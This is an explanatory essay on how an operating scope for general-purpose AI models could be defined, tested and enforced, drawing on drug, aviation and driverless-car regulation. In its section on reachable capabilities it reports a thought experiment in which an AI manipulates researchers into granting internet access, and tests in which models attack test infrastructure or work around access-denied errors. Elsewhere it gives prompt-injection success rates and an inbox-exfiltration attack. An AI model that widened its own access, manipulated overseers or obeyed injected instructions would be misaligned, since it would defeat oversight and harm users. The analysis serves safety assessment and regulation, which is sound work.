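# Defining an operating scope for general-purpose AI models, and detecting when it expands

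## How drugs, aircraft and self-driving cars are approved for limited uses

An operating scope is the set of conditions under which a product has been assessed and accepted for use. Regulators approve a drug for certain illnesses at certain doses, an aircraft up to a certain weight, and a driverless taxi within a certain area. The evidence for approval comes from roughly the same conditions, so a regulator can compare how people use the product with what the evidence supports. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, are released to the public without a scope this definite. To judge whether an AI model could have one, we can start with how the older scopes work and where they fail.

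### A drug label

Before selling the antidepressant venlafaxine in the United States, its manufacturer had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug was safe and effective for its intended uses. FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* explains that "safe" means the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use. Calling a drug safe therefore makes no sense without specifying the use.

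The capsule's label sets out that use. The indications, the conditions the drug may treat, are major depression, generalised anxiety disorder, social anxiety disorder and panic disorder. The patients are adults; nobody has established that the drug is safe and effective in children. For depression, the usual starting dose is 75 mg a day and the maximum is 225 mg. The most prominent warning concerns suicidal thoughts in children and young adults. The label also rules out combining venlafaxine with MAO inhibitors, an older class of antidepressants.

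A doctor can step outside any one of these limits while keeping to the rest. *Off-Label Use of Drugs* (2015) gives the examples of venlafaxine at 300 mg a day, which is an unapproved dose, and anaesthetics given to children, who are an unapproved population. Both are ordinary medical practice. Once a drug is on the market, doctors may generally prescribe it for an unapproved use if they judge it appropriate for the patient. They can do so because the FDA regulates the product and, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*, has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine. The manufacturer, however, cannot add an indication to the label on its own authority, and it can be prosecuted for promoting the drug for an unapproved use.

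Off-label use is common. According to the Congressional Research Service, more than half of cancer drug use is off-label, and the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive cites a Dutch study that put the share at 22.7% of prescriptions for children. A manufacturer can apply to add a use to the label by filing a supplemental application with new trials. Many don't, because the trials are slow and expensive, might fail, and concern a drug that doctors already prescribe. The label therefore remains a fair summary of the evidence but doesn't show how doctors actually use the drug. This seems a real weakness of any scope that users can widen without the supplier, because the supplier then has much less reason to collect the missing evidence.

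### An aircraft type

The Cessna 172S is a four-seat, single-engine aeroplane that many flying schools use. Its approved flight manual sets a maximum take-off weight of 2,550 pounds in normal operation and a never-exceed speed of 163 knots. The manual also permits a pilot to fly a suitably equipped aircraft by day or night, by sight or on instruments, but not into known icing.

Some of these limits depend on one another. For example, the heavier the aircraft, the narrower the range in which its centre of gravity may lie. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) distinguish the range each parameter may take from the relations among parameters, such as how safe landing speed varies with the weather. The ranges are often easy to write down, but they argue that the relations can be almost impossible to define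 in advance when they involve something as complex as weather. They propose deriving the permitted region from recorded data instead.

US aviation rules forbid anyone to operate a civil aircraft outside the limitations in its manual and on its placards. Unlike a doctor, who can prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, a pilot has no discretion to exceed the aircraft's weight limit except in an emergency, even if they think a heavier load would probably be safe.

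The manufacturer has a separate duty, which applies to the design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a particular design. Anyone who makes a change that appreciably affects weight, strength, reliability or handling, such as a workshop fitting a more powerful engine, must show that the altered aircraft still meets the standards, and gets a supplemental certificate if it does. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly everything again, the applicant needs a new type certificate.

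### A driverless taxi permit

Waymo carries paying passengers in California in cars with nobody at the wheel. This case is the closest to AI because the authorities wrote the limit for software. The limit is called an operational design domain (ODD). California's regulations define it as the domain in which an automated system "is designed to properly operate", and give area, road type, speed, weather and time of day as examples of what it should specify.

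Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers every type of road, every speed limit, every hour of the day, and all rain and fog. The only real limits are that it excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has widely built up on the road, and deployment outside the mapped area. Waymo's first deployment permit was much narrower. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2021) let it operate in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with limits up to 65 mph, in rain and light fog. Cruise, a rival, got a permit the same day for parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph. Narrow permits still exist. On the list that the California DMV (2026) published in November, Mercedes-Benz may deploy its system only on certain freeways and highways, in daytime, at up to 40 mph.

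Two agencies have to agree before Waymo can carry fare-paying passengers in a new area. The DMV goes first and judges whether the cars can drive there safely. The present rules date from 28 April 2026, and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that need its approval in advance:

- a different level of automation, on the industry's standard scale
- a new type of road
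- a top speed more than 15 mph above the approved one
- new territory
- the removal of a restricted condition, such as a ban on driving in heavy fog
- another make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours

For any of these, the company must submit an updated safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. An ordinary light vehicle also needs at least 25,000 miles of autonomous test driving throughout the intended ODD, half the distance required for a first permit. The company must also certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the ODD. Drug labels have no comparable requirement, and a drug can still take effect in a patient its label doesn't cover.

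The California Public Utilities Commission reviews passenger safety after the DMV has given its approval. For Waymo's latest expansion, the second approval came almost nine months after the first. On 21 November 2025 the DMV, under the earlier version of its rules, approved a new vehicle and a much larger driving area. As CBS News reported in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025), the area grew from the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and mainly the city of Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Waymo sent the commission a revised passenger safety plan in January 2026. San Diego's transit operator protested that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, and asked for a local say. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the protest because road safety was the DMV's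 responsibility and local control was a question for rulemaking. Commission staff asked for more information on children riding alone and on large disruptions, and approved the plan on 14 August 2026.

New driving software is not one of the seven changes, so Waymo can replace the code that steers the car, in the same vehicles on the same roads, without an amended application. However, the DMV may immediately suspend a company's permit if the company deploys autonomous functions it never disclosed. The aviation rule is nearly the opposite, because a change to an aircraft's design reopens its approval.

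Checking that a system stays within its scope also does not detect failures inside that scope. On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's autonomous vehicles from the state's freeways because they kept driving into active construction zones, KQED reported in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Three had entered a closure on Route 101 that same week, and similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. The approved ODD included freeways, and its published description makes no exception for roadworks. Going by that description, a monitor that only checked whether a car was within its permitted conditions would have reported nothing wrong. The scope did allow the DMV to withdraw permission for freeways alone until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, and to leave the rest of the service running. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets,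 according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

### What makes these limits work

Approvals for drugs, aircraft and self-driving taxis all set limits that another person can check, and each is based on evidence collected under the conditions it specifies. They also rely on someone being able to notice a breach and someone having the power to respond, but these safeguards are much stronger for some than for others.

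A pharmacist filling a prescription for 300 mg of venlafaxine can see that the dose is high. But the prescription often carries no diagnosis, so the pharmacist may not know that the drug is for a condition outside the label. An insurer may find out and can refuse to pay. The FDA doesn't monitor individual prescriptions and would have little power over the doctor if it did. The Cessna's pilot adds up the weights before take-off and can see the speed limit as a red line on the airspeed indicator. The FAA can suspend the pilot's licence, but if a small aircraft flies 100 pounds too heavy and lands safely, there may be no evidence that it was overweight.

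Waymo's cars are much easier to monitor. The software has to track the car's location in order to drive, so it can detect when the car leaves the map. The California DMV may demand a report on any operation outside the ODD, including the coordinates and the software version. It can then reduce the fleet size, the operating hours or the ODD, or require a person in the car, and it can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

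The limits also fall on different people. The drug label binds the manufacturer but not the prescriber, while the flight manual binds whoever is flying. Waymo develops the software, runs the fleet and holds the permit, and passengers can't make the car leave its approved area. If a manufacturer instead sells self-driving cars to the public, California requires it to teach buyers the ODD and to keep a customer's car from driving itself on public roads until the customer has installed the available safety updates. The manufacturer therefore remains responsible, and keeps some control, after the sale.

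### What a general-purpose model is made of

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the ODD from cars to AI in general. Breaking one product, OpenAI's assistant ChatGPT, into its parts helps show what such a limit could apply to.

A general-purpose AI system is built around a model, which is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with the code that computes with them. Training sets the weights. A computer predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, measures how wrong the prediction was, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this a vast number of times. Because the writing includes legal advice, chemistry, love letters and computer programs, the model can produce all of these, which is what "general-purpose" means. Venlafaxine entered trials as a treatment for depression,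 but a general-purpose model has no single use like that for an assessor to start from.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. OpenAI used it, along with people's ratings of the model's answers, to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. OpenAI has also let business customers fine-tune some of its models on their own examples. A fine-tuned model is strictly a different model from the original, and it may answer some requests that the original refused.

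Ordinary software called the scaffold connects the model to users and tools. When a user asks ChatGPT for tomorrow's flights from Lisbon, the scaffold combines OpenAI's standing instructions, the conversation so far, perhaps some notes saved from earlier conversations, and a description of the available tools into one long text, which it passes to the model. A tool is anything the scaffold can operate for the model, such as a search engine. The model returns a search request, written in a fixed format. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again, repeating this process until the model returns an answer instead of a request. The model only produces output and never accesses the internet itself. The scaffold determines whether a given line of that output is shown on a screen or triggers a web search or a purchase.

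Changing a product's tools can therefore greatly change what it does, even if the model's weights stay the same. ChatGPT had no web access when it launched in November 2022. OpenAI added browsing and the ability to run programs in 2023, and in July 2025 it added an agent mode that operates a web browser by itself, clicking and filling in forms. OpenAI also retrained and replaced the underlying models during this period, so both the software and the tools around it changed. The new tools were comparable to new road types and territory under California's rules for self-driving cars, but no regulator had to approve any of these changes in advance.

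Other companies also build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI rents access to them over the internet, and a bank or a hospital can send them text from its own scaffold, with its own instructions and tools. OpenAI is then the provider, which supplies the model, and the bank is the deployer, which puts it to use. The provider runs the model on its own machines, so it can see the text going in and out and can close the account, but it may know little about what the bank's software does with the answers.

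Even that link does not exist for open-weight models. The provider publishes the model's weights, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss, and anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, fine-tune it and connect it to any tools. OpenAI does not see how these copies are used and cannot recall them.

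## What an operating scope for an AI model would have to be

An operating scope for an AI model is the set of conditions of use under which an assessor tested the system and accepted its risk. It would have to cover whatever can change from one product to another: who the users are, which tools the model can use, how much it does without a person's approval, which version of the weights it runs, and what scaffold surrounds it. Each combination of these is a configuration.

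A scope can be short. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a system that is safe as long as it takes only text, gets that text from internal data sources, and serves authorised employees. A scanned letter from a customer is outside this scope. The system may handle it just as safely, but nobody has shown that it does. Khlaaf notes that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties and ignore the conditions it operates in, and argues that it would be unproductive to insist on evaluating a general-purpose model for every conceivable task first. An assessor who starts from a scope only has to evaluate the system under the conditions in it.

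### What a scope is not

A system's capabilities are the things it can do, and most products can do things outside their scope. The Cessna would probably still take off slightly above its weight limit. The limit is the highest weight at which the manufacturer has shown that the plane flies safely.

Intended use is the provider's account of what a product is for. Under the EU's AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" includes "the specific context and conditions of use", and it comes from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A provider can write all this without testing anything, so it is not an operating scope, although it could resemble one. If a company tries an assistant only in an office and then advertises it for hospital wards, the wards are part of the intended use but outside the operating scope.

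A usage policy is a set of rules that customers accept, such as a ban on fraud. Breaking the policy is separate from leaving the operating scope, since a fraudster can break the policy without changing the configuration, and a well-intentioned hospital can leave the scope.

An operating scope has to specify the model's safeguards, which are mechanisms that lower risk, such as a filter on certain requests. We can count them as part of the scaffold. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic launched one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Evidence that Fable is safe for its users therefore doesn't show that Mythos is safe for the people who use it.

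A safeguard's effect also depends on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model, compares several models on deliberately tricky office tasks. OpenAI tested each model with and without a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The older GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm such as unauthorised transactions or leaked data in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 3.4% and 3.0%. On these tasks, leaving the policy out of a scope would be a serious mistake for Sol but a fairly small one for Astra.

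### What a system can do now and what it could reach

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, use the word "affordances" for the resources and opportunities for acting on the world that a system has, such as internet access. The framework comes from Apollo Research, an organisation in London that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It separates three kinds of capability:

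- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do if it had any affordances you like.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could get hold of from its present position.

A chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat, but it has no contextual capability to do so until somebody loads and runs it. Similarly, a system may have the absolute capability to browse the web but lack the contextual capability because it has no internet connection. GPT-4 might not have been able to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but if it could browse the web, it could find an online calculator, which made the addition a reachable capability. Current models can do such sums unaided, but any tool that leads to other tools can still make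 new capabilities reachable in this way.

On this account, giving a system more affordances enlarges the other two sets but doesn't change its absolute capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues treat a system's standing prompts as part of the system itself, because a manual for hacking software, placed in the prompt, can teach a model to use that software. Scaffolding therefore changes the affordances through its programs and the absolute capabilities through its prompts. We don't need to separate these effects to define an operating scope, since either one changes the configuration.

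An assessor has to consider reachable capabilities because a system might widen its own affordances. In a 2023 thought experiment, a system that can only talk to researchers through a terminal manipulates them into giving it internet access. OpenAI has since tested for something similar by giving models extremely hard hacking exercises, where the aim is to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It planted a second hidden text in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the models were not supposed to attack. With production safeguards off and reasoning effort at its maximum, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. In another test, Astra tried to get around barriers such as access-denied errors in 19% of runs.

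The framework's main policy recommendation is that auditors should examine decisions that expand a system's affordances, such as decisions to distribute it more widely, add interfaces or scaffolding, or weaken its guardrails. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) describes the auditor's job as assessing the risks of each proposed change, such as a public release, internet access or publication of the weights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has since adopted the term "affordances". Taken literally, the recommendation would require an audit for every new tool, and companies add tools constantly. A scope could make the recommendation workable, because auditors would approve a range of configurations in advance and review only changes that go beyond it.

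### The formal statement

Write *c* for a configuration and *R(c)* for the risk of running the system in it, for instance the probability of a particular serious harm over a year of use. The assessor chooses a limit *r* and a set *S* of configurations. The certificate is then the claim that

*R(c)* < *r* for every *c* in *S*.

A scope expansion is a move to some *c* outside *S*, whether the provider, the deployer, a user or the system itself makes it. The risk may still be below *r* outside *S*, but the certificate is not evidence that it is.

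*R* depends on the configuration as well as the model. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. A definition of *R* therefore has to include how much exposure the system gets. The rate over many attempts can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate by assuming that attempts are independent, because ten independent attempts at 17.8% each would succeed 86% of the time, more than the rate observed by the 200th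 attempt.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an operational design domain for AI agents as a certified subset of the possible states of the world. Its example is a care-home robot that may not enter a room where a clinical procedure is under way, and may use a dim corridor only below a certain speed. Inside the domain, a separate "autonomy envelope" sets the robot's level of autonomy, the actions and tools it may use, and how long it may run before a checkpoint.

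Their guarantees are probabilities estimated from records of the system running, and they point out that anyone who replaces the underlying model has to estimate those probabilities again. In the notation above, new weights mean a new *c*. The world can also change while *c* stays the same. If attackers invent a better prompt injection, *R(c)* may rise above *r* without any expansion, so a certificate needs either an expiry date or continued testing.

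Bensalem and colleagues also want guarantees to weaken gradually as a system departs from its assumptions, instead of ending abruptly at the boundary. That requires a way to measure how far one behaviour is from another. Engineers have such measures for speeds and distances, but not yet for the range of meanings that language models handle. Until they do, a configuration just outside *S* is no better guaranteed than one far outside it.

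### Testing 1,024 configurations

Suppose an assessor divides each of the five dimensions into four levels, from narrow to wide:

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | named staff | all staff | customers with accounts | anyone |
| Tools | none | web search | search and private files | search, private files, email and payments |
| Autonomy | a person approves every action | a person approves payments and messages | a person reviews the log afterwards | no review |
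| Weights | the provider's original | fine-tuning by the provider | fine-tuning by customers on vetted examples | fine-tuning on anything |
| Scaffold | one answer at a time | runs of up to an hour | runs of up to a day | teams of copies running for days |

That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 configurations. At a week each, a single team would need almost 20 years. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a thousand, you need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, or about three million trials across all the configurations.

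*TestifAI* (2026) describes software testers' standard response to this problem. They assume that most failures come from a few settings interacting, and build a "covering array", a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two settings, or any three. Ten yes-or-no settings also make 1,024 configurations, but according to *FairSense* (2025), 12 of them are enough to include every pair of values. For the table above, 16 tests would cover every pair of levels and 64 would cover every three.

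I would not certify anything on pairs alone, however, because some of the best-known dangers of AI agents require three properties at once. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists them: the agent reads untrustworthy material, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If an agent has all three, a spam email can instruct it to collect the contents of your inbox and send them to the attacker. If any one is missing, that attack fails. Under Meta's rule, an agent may have two of the properties in a session, but needs supervision, such as a person's approval, if it has all three. Suppose an agent is tested once with none of the properties and once with each of the three possible pairs. Those four tests cover every combination of settings for any two properties, but they omit the configuration with all three, which is the one that allows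 the attack.

If risk never falls as a dimension widens, the assessor could cover the table with far fewer tests. In symbols, the condition is that *R(c′)* ≥ *R(c)* whenever *c′* is at least as wide as *c* in every dimension. A pass for the widest configuration would then cover the other 1,023. That configuration, with anonymous users, customised weights and unsupervised teams of copies, would very likely fail, but the assessor could instead test level 3 in every dimension. A pass there would cover 3⁵ = 243 configurations.

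A scope can also limit combinations instead of setting a separate maximum for each dimension, much as the Cessna's permitted centre of gravity depends on its weight. Under Meta's rule, testing the three permitted pairs would cover all seven combinations allowed without supervision, again provided that adding a property never lowers the risk.

### Does a search tool raise the risk?

Web search is a good test of the assumption because it can reduce errors and also expose the model to hostile pages. Both effects are real, though the numbers in this example are invented. A medical assistant is allowed at most ten dangerous outcomes in 10,000 answers. Without search, it gives 30 dangerous answers, mostly because its knowledge is out of date. With search, it gives five, and hostile pages hijack it twice, so only the wider configuration meets the limit, with seven dangerous outcomes in total.

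In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested how well models answer questions when given Wikipedia articles. They chose the articles themselves, so search quality could not affect the results. On ordinary factual questions, five small open-weight models were right 4–10% of the time without documents and 82–92% of the time when one of the articles contained the answer. On harmful questions, about subjects such as explosives and fraud, the share of correct answers rose from 6–26% without documents to 41–91% when an article contained the answer. The models' ability to use documents therefore makes them more reliable, but also more useful to someone with bad intentions.

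When the articles were about irrelevant, harmless subjects, however, the share of harmful questions answered correctly fell to 3.2% or less, lower than with no documents. Articles on the right topic but without the answer lowered the share for three models and raised it slightly for two. I would be careful about calling the falls an improvement in safety, since a model may have failed to find the answer in what it was given, which Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish from being unwilling to help. But the falls do show that "has search" is too coarse a level, because the risk depends on what the search finds.

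In an earlier experiment, reported in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) widened five models' access in steps, from no retrieval to Wikipedia to the open web. They measured how often the models refused questions from four sets, two about bias and two about harmful requests. Adding Wikipedia lowered refusals in all 20 comparisons. Moving from Wikipedia to the open web with the same agent software lowered refusals in 12, raised them in seven and left one unchanged, and many of these differences were within the margin of error. The assumption therefore held for the first step but is unproven for the second. The models were small or are now old, so the effect could well go in a different direction for current ones.

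The danger from hostile pages is shrinking. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI estimates an attack success rate over 15 attempts of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. As this risk falls, the benefit of better information is more likely to outweigh it. A search tool could therefore raise the total risk of one model but lower that of its successor.

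The assessor can keep part of the shortcut by treating each harm separately. Errors from stale knowledge are probably worst without search. Hijacking is worst with search, private files and the power to send messages, and help with crime is worst when the answer is in the documents. Three tests, each under the worst conditions for one harm, could then cover a large set of configurations. This works only if the risk of each harm never falls as the configuration moves toward the worst conditions for that harm, and someone has to check this.

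### Five conditions for a usable scope

For a scope to do the work that a drug label or a driving permit does, it should meet five conditions:

1. The assessor can state each limit in terms that another person can check.
2. The levels of each dimension have an order, so that a test at one level counts for others.
3. Evidence attaches to the levels, from tests at those levels or at worse ones.
4. Somebody can observe a breach.
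5. Somebody can enforce the limit.

The office system that takes only text, from internal sources, for authorised employees meets most of these requirements. A company can write down which employees are authorised, and they are a subset of all employees, who are a subset of the public. A login detects and blocks outsiders who try to get in. The restriction to internal sources is harder to check. If an employee pastes in a paragraph from a stranger's email, the software treats it as text from an authorised user, and untrusted material enters the system unnoticed.

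Evidence is difficult for a different reason. Behavioural tests can show that a system has a dangerous ability but, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, cannot conclusively show that it lacks one. For example, The Decoder reports that browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the model will face, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. But real attackers don't choose their methods at random, and they keep trying new ones.

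Some conditions matter more to a scope than others. If the levels have no order, the assessor needs more tests. If nobody can observe breaches, a limit may still hold because the system makes them impossible. California, for example, requires that driverless cars be unable to drive themselves outside their approved domain. Where prevention isn't possible, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* suggests detecting when the system leaves its scope and having it halt, reduce its functions or hand over to a person. But without evidence, even a precise and strictly enforced scope is only a statement of intended use.

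## Intended use: approving a model for particular tasks

For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a drug's indications would be a list of tasks, such as checking contracts or renewing prescriptions. An assessor could test the model on each task.

### Khlaaf's argument

Khlaaf made the case for this in March 2023, when most people used a language model by typing a question and reading the answer. The argument has four steps:

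1. An assessor can judge a system's risk only against an operating envelope, the conditions in which its designers meant it to work.
2. General-purpose models have no defined envelope.
3. Without one, the possible applications, and therefore the risks, are too numerous to assess.
4. Whoever deploys such a model should therefore define an operational design domain and assess each intended use separately.

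The precedent for approving an AI model for particular tasks is aviation's type certificate, which covers one design. No standard procedure exists for certifying a "generic" vehicle for every domain.

Khlaaf also argues that a system can do exactly what its makers want and still be unsafe. An advertising tool that persuades people to gamble more may work as intended and harm them. An approval therefore has to cover the harm a use causes when the system works correctly, as well as the harm caused by errors.

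The proposed design domain has five categories:

- **Application:** one of 17 broad fields, such as human health, law, finance or defence.
- **Users and agents:** the people who use the system, the people it makes judgements about, those who label its data, and anyone who supervises it.
- **Vector:** the part of the system where a harm can arise or spread, such as the training data, a sensor or an interface.
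- **Protected characteristics:** race, age, disability and similar attributes.
- **Assets:** what the organisation has to protect, including its data, money and computing power.

The scheme has no separate category for autonomy or scaffolding. It lists human supervision as a type of user and "tooling" among the assets. An assistant that answers one question could therefore have nearly the same entry as an agent that works alone for a day. Anyone using the scheme today would have to add both categories.

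An assessor works through combinations of the categories and lists the hazards. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training images include too few people with darker skin. The field is health, the vector is training data, the characteristic is race, and the likely harm is a missed cancer. The assessor then rates the hazard by severity and probability, in this case "critical" and "probable". Khlaaf doesn't explain how to estimate the probability and calls this an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

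### How far the premises hold

The first premise is right about errors. A wrong number that is harmless in a pub quiz can kill in a drug dose. The premise is weaker for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to break into a company's network can ask any sufficiently able model for help, whether its provider approved it for tutoring or for tax returns. Developers already test for hacking ability without knowing which products will use the model. Khlaaf replies that even a risk common to several fields can have different sources and consequences in each. That is true, but it doesn't make a general test of hacking ability useless. The third premise is therefore slightly too strong. Nobody can assess every error in every use, but assessors can test for a short list of severe misuses across all uses.

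The fourth step depends on how finely the assessor divides up the uses. "Human health" includes explaining a blood test, judging a photograph of a mole and renewing a prescription for venlafaxine. Passing one of these tasks is poor evidence that a model can do the others. But if the assessor splits health and the other 16 fields into hundreds of tasks each, the workload that Khlaaf wanted to avoid returns. Drug regulators face the same problem in principle, since there are thousands of illnesses. They manage because a manufacturer applies for one indication at a time and pays for the trials, and nobody has to test the drug for other illnesses.

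That works only if the untested uses stay separate from the tested ones, which they don't in a general chatbot. Users can ask for a poem, a contract or a diagnosis in the same text box. A single conversation can also move from a tested use to an untested one. Someone may ask for help writing to their employer about sick leave, mention their symptoms, and then ask what is wrong with them. The provider might have approved the model for the first request but not the last, yet the user got from one to the other without opening another product or changing a setting.

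### Medical advice from general chatbots

Medicine is the hardest case because medical use is common, useful and sometimes dangerous. According to eMarketer's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*, the patient-safety organisation ECRI ranked chatbot misuse first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on health records that users upload. OpenAI offers it for explaining test results and preparing for appointments, and states that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The disclaimer describes how OpenAI wants people to use the product, but it doesn't change the model's medical knowledge, and a user with a persistent cough can still ask what is causing it.

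Instructing the model directly doesn't reliably work either, at least with the two language models that Gary Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania tested by simulating how a clinician might use them. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that both gave the kind of decision support that a medical device gives, even when Weissman had directed them not to. Newer models may obey such an instruction more consistently. The two tested models departed from it most often in simulated emergencies. In an emergency, a bystander with no medical training may badly need an answer, and a model that always refused would stay within its intended use but could leave someone to die.

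*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that medical disclaimers in models' answers became less common between 2022 and 2025. It tested several generations of models on medical material that included 500 mammograms and 500 chest X-rays. A provider's website may therefore list diagnosis as an excluded use while its model interprets an X-ray without a disclaimer.

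Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other purposes. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that exempt software must meet four criteria. For example, it can't be meant to analyse medical images. It must also support a clinician's decision without driving it, and let the clinician understand the reasons for a recommendation. When a chatbot advises a patient directly, no clinician checks its advice, so the CITI Program, which provides compliance training, describes decision support for patients as "generally device territory".

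Whether a general chatbot counts as a medical device depends on how the FDA establishes its maker's intention. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by two Harvard student authors, points out that the agency can look beyond advertising to the product's design, its distribution and what the maker knows about how people use it. OpenAI acknowledges that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health. The article concludes that ChatGPT Health, without safeguards against use for diagnosis, is an unregulated medical device.

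Actual use is better evidence of intended use than a disclaimer is. But if a provider intends every use that it knows about and doesn't prevent, then any popular general chatbot is a medical device and, by similar reasoning, a legal and financial adviser. That may fairly describe how people use it, but the provider would then need evidence for an enormous number of uses, which is where Khlaaf's argument began.

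The FDA has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach, according to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). It revised its guidance on decision-support software on 6 January 2026, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, described that revision and a companion document as efforts to "cut unnecessary regulation" (Arnold & Porter, *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products*, 2026). In July an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. People can therefore get medical advice from products that no regulator has approved for that use.

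### "Intended purpose" in the EU

The EU's AI Act also starts from what the provider intends. A system is high-risk if, for example, its provider intends it to rank job applicants or decide who gets credit. The provider must then manage the risks of that use, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. This approach suits a program that only ranks job applicants much better than it suits a general assistant.

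If a provider describes its assistant only as "a helpful tool for work", it has named no high-risk purpose, so the duties for hiring software may never apply, even if recruiters use the assistant every day. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but it defines misuse as a departure from the intended purpose, so almost no use counts as misuse if that purpose is vague enough.

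If a provider named nearly every purpose, including hiring, credit and exam marking, it would have to supply evidence for each one. This gives providers a reason to leave out the high-risk purposes or forbid them.

The Act partly deals with this by moving the duties. A company that gives a general assistant a high-risk purpose can legally become the provider. A small recruitment agency could then have to produce documentation for a model whose training data it has never seen. The original provider normally has to supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use can therefore change who has to produce the evidence, even though the software is the same. Someone who uses the assistant privately, for instance to ask about chest pain, doesn't take on a deployer's duties.

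The difficulty remains even when a model has a narrow medical purpose. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* considers providers that fine-tune a general model for one medical task and seek approval under the EU's separate law on medical devices. It argues that the model's remaining general abilities conflict with that law's established approach to risk management. The maker of a medical chatbot that can also write essays and software can't list most of the things it might do, as the manufacturer of an infusion pump can.

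The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply regardless of what the products built on them are for. Providers of these models must document the tasks the models are meant to perform, and California similarly requires developers of frontier models to publish intended uses. Neither requirement limits how many tasks or uses can be listed.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has tried a much narrower approval, a pilot in which an AI system decides whether to renew patients' existing prescriptions. The company Doctronic has run it since January 2026. Normally only licensed professionals may make these decisions, so the state agreed not to enforce certain rules against the company while it stays within agreed terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which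 the parties signed in October 2025, sets out those terms.

The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days for a Utah resident. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Schedule C of the agreement lists 192 permitted drugs and combinations, including vitamin E, blood thinners and venlafaxine (number 190).

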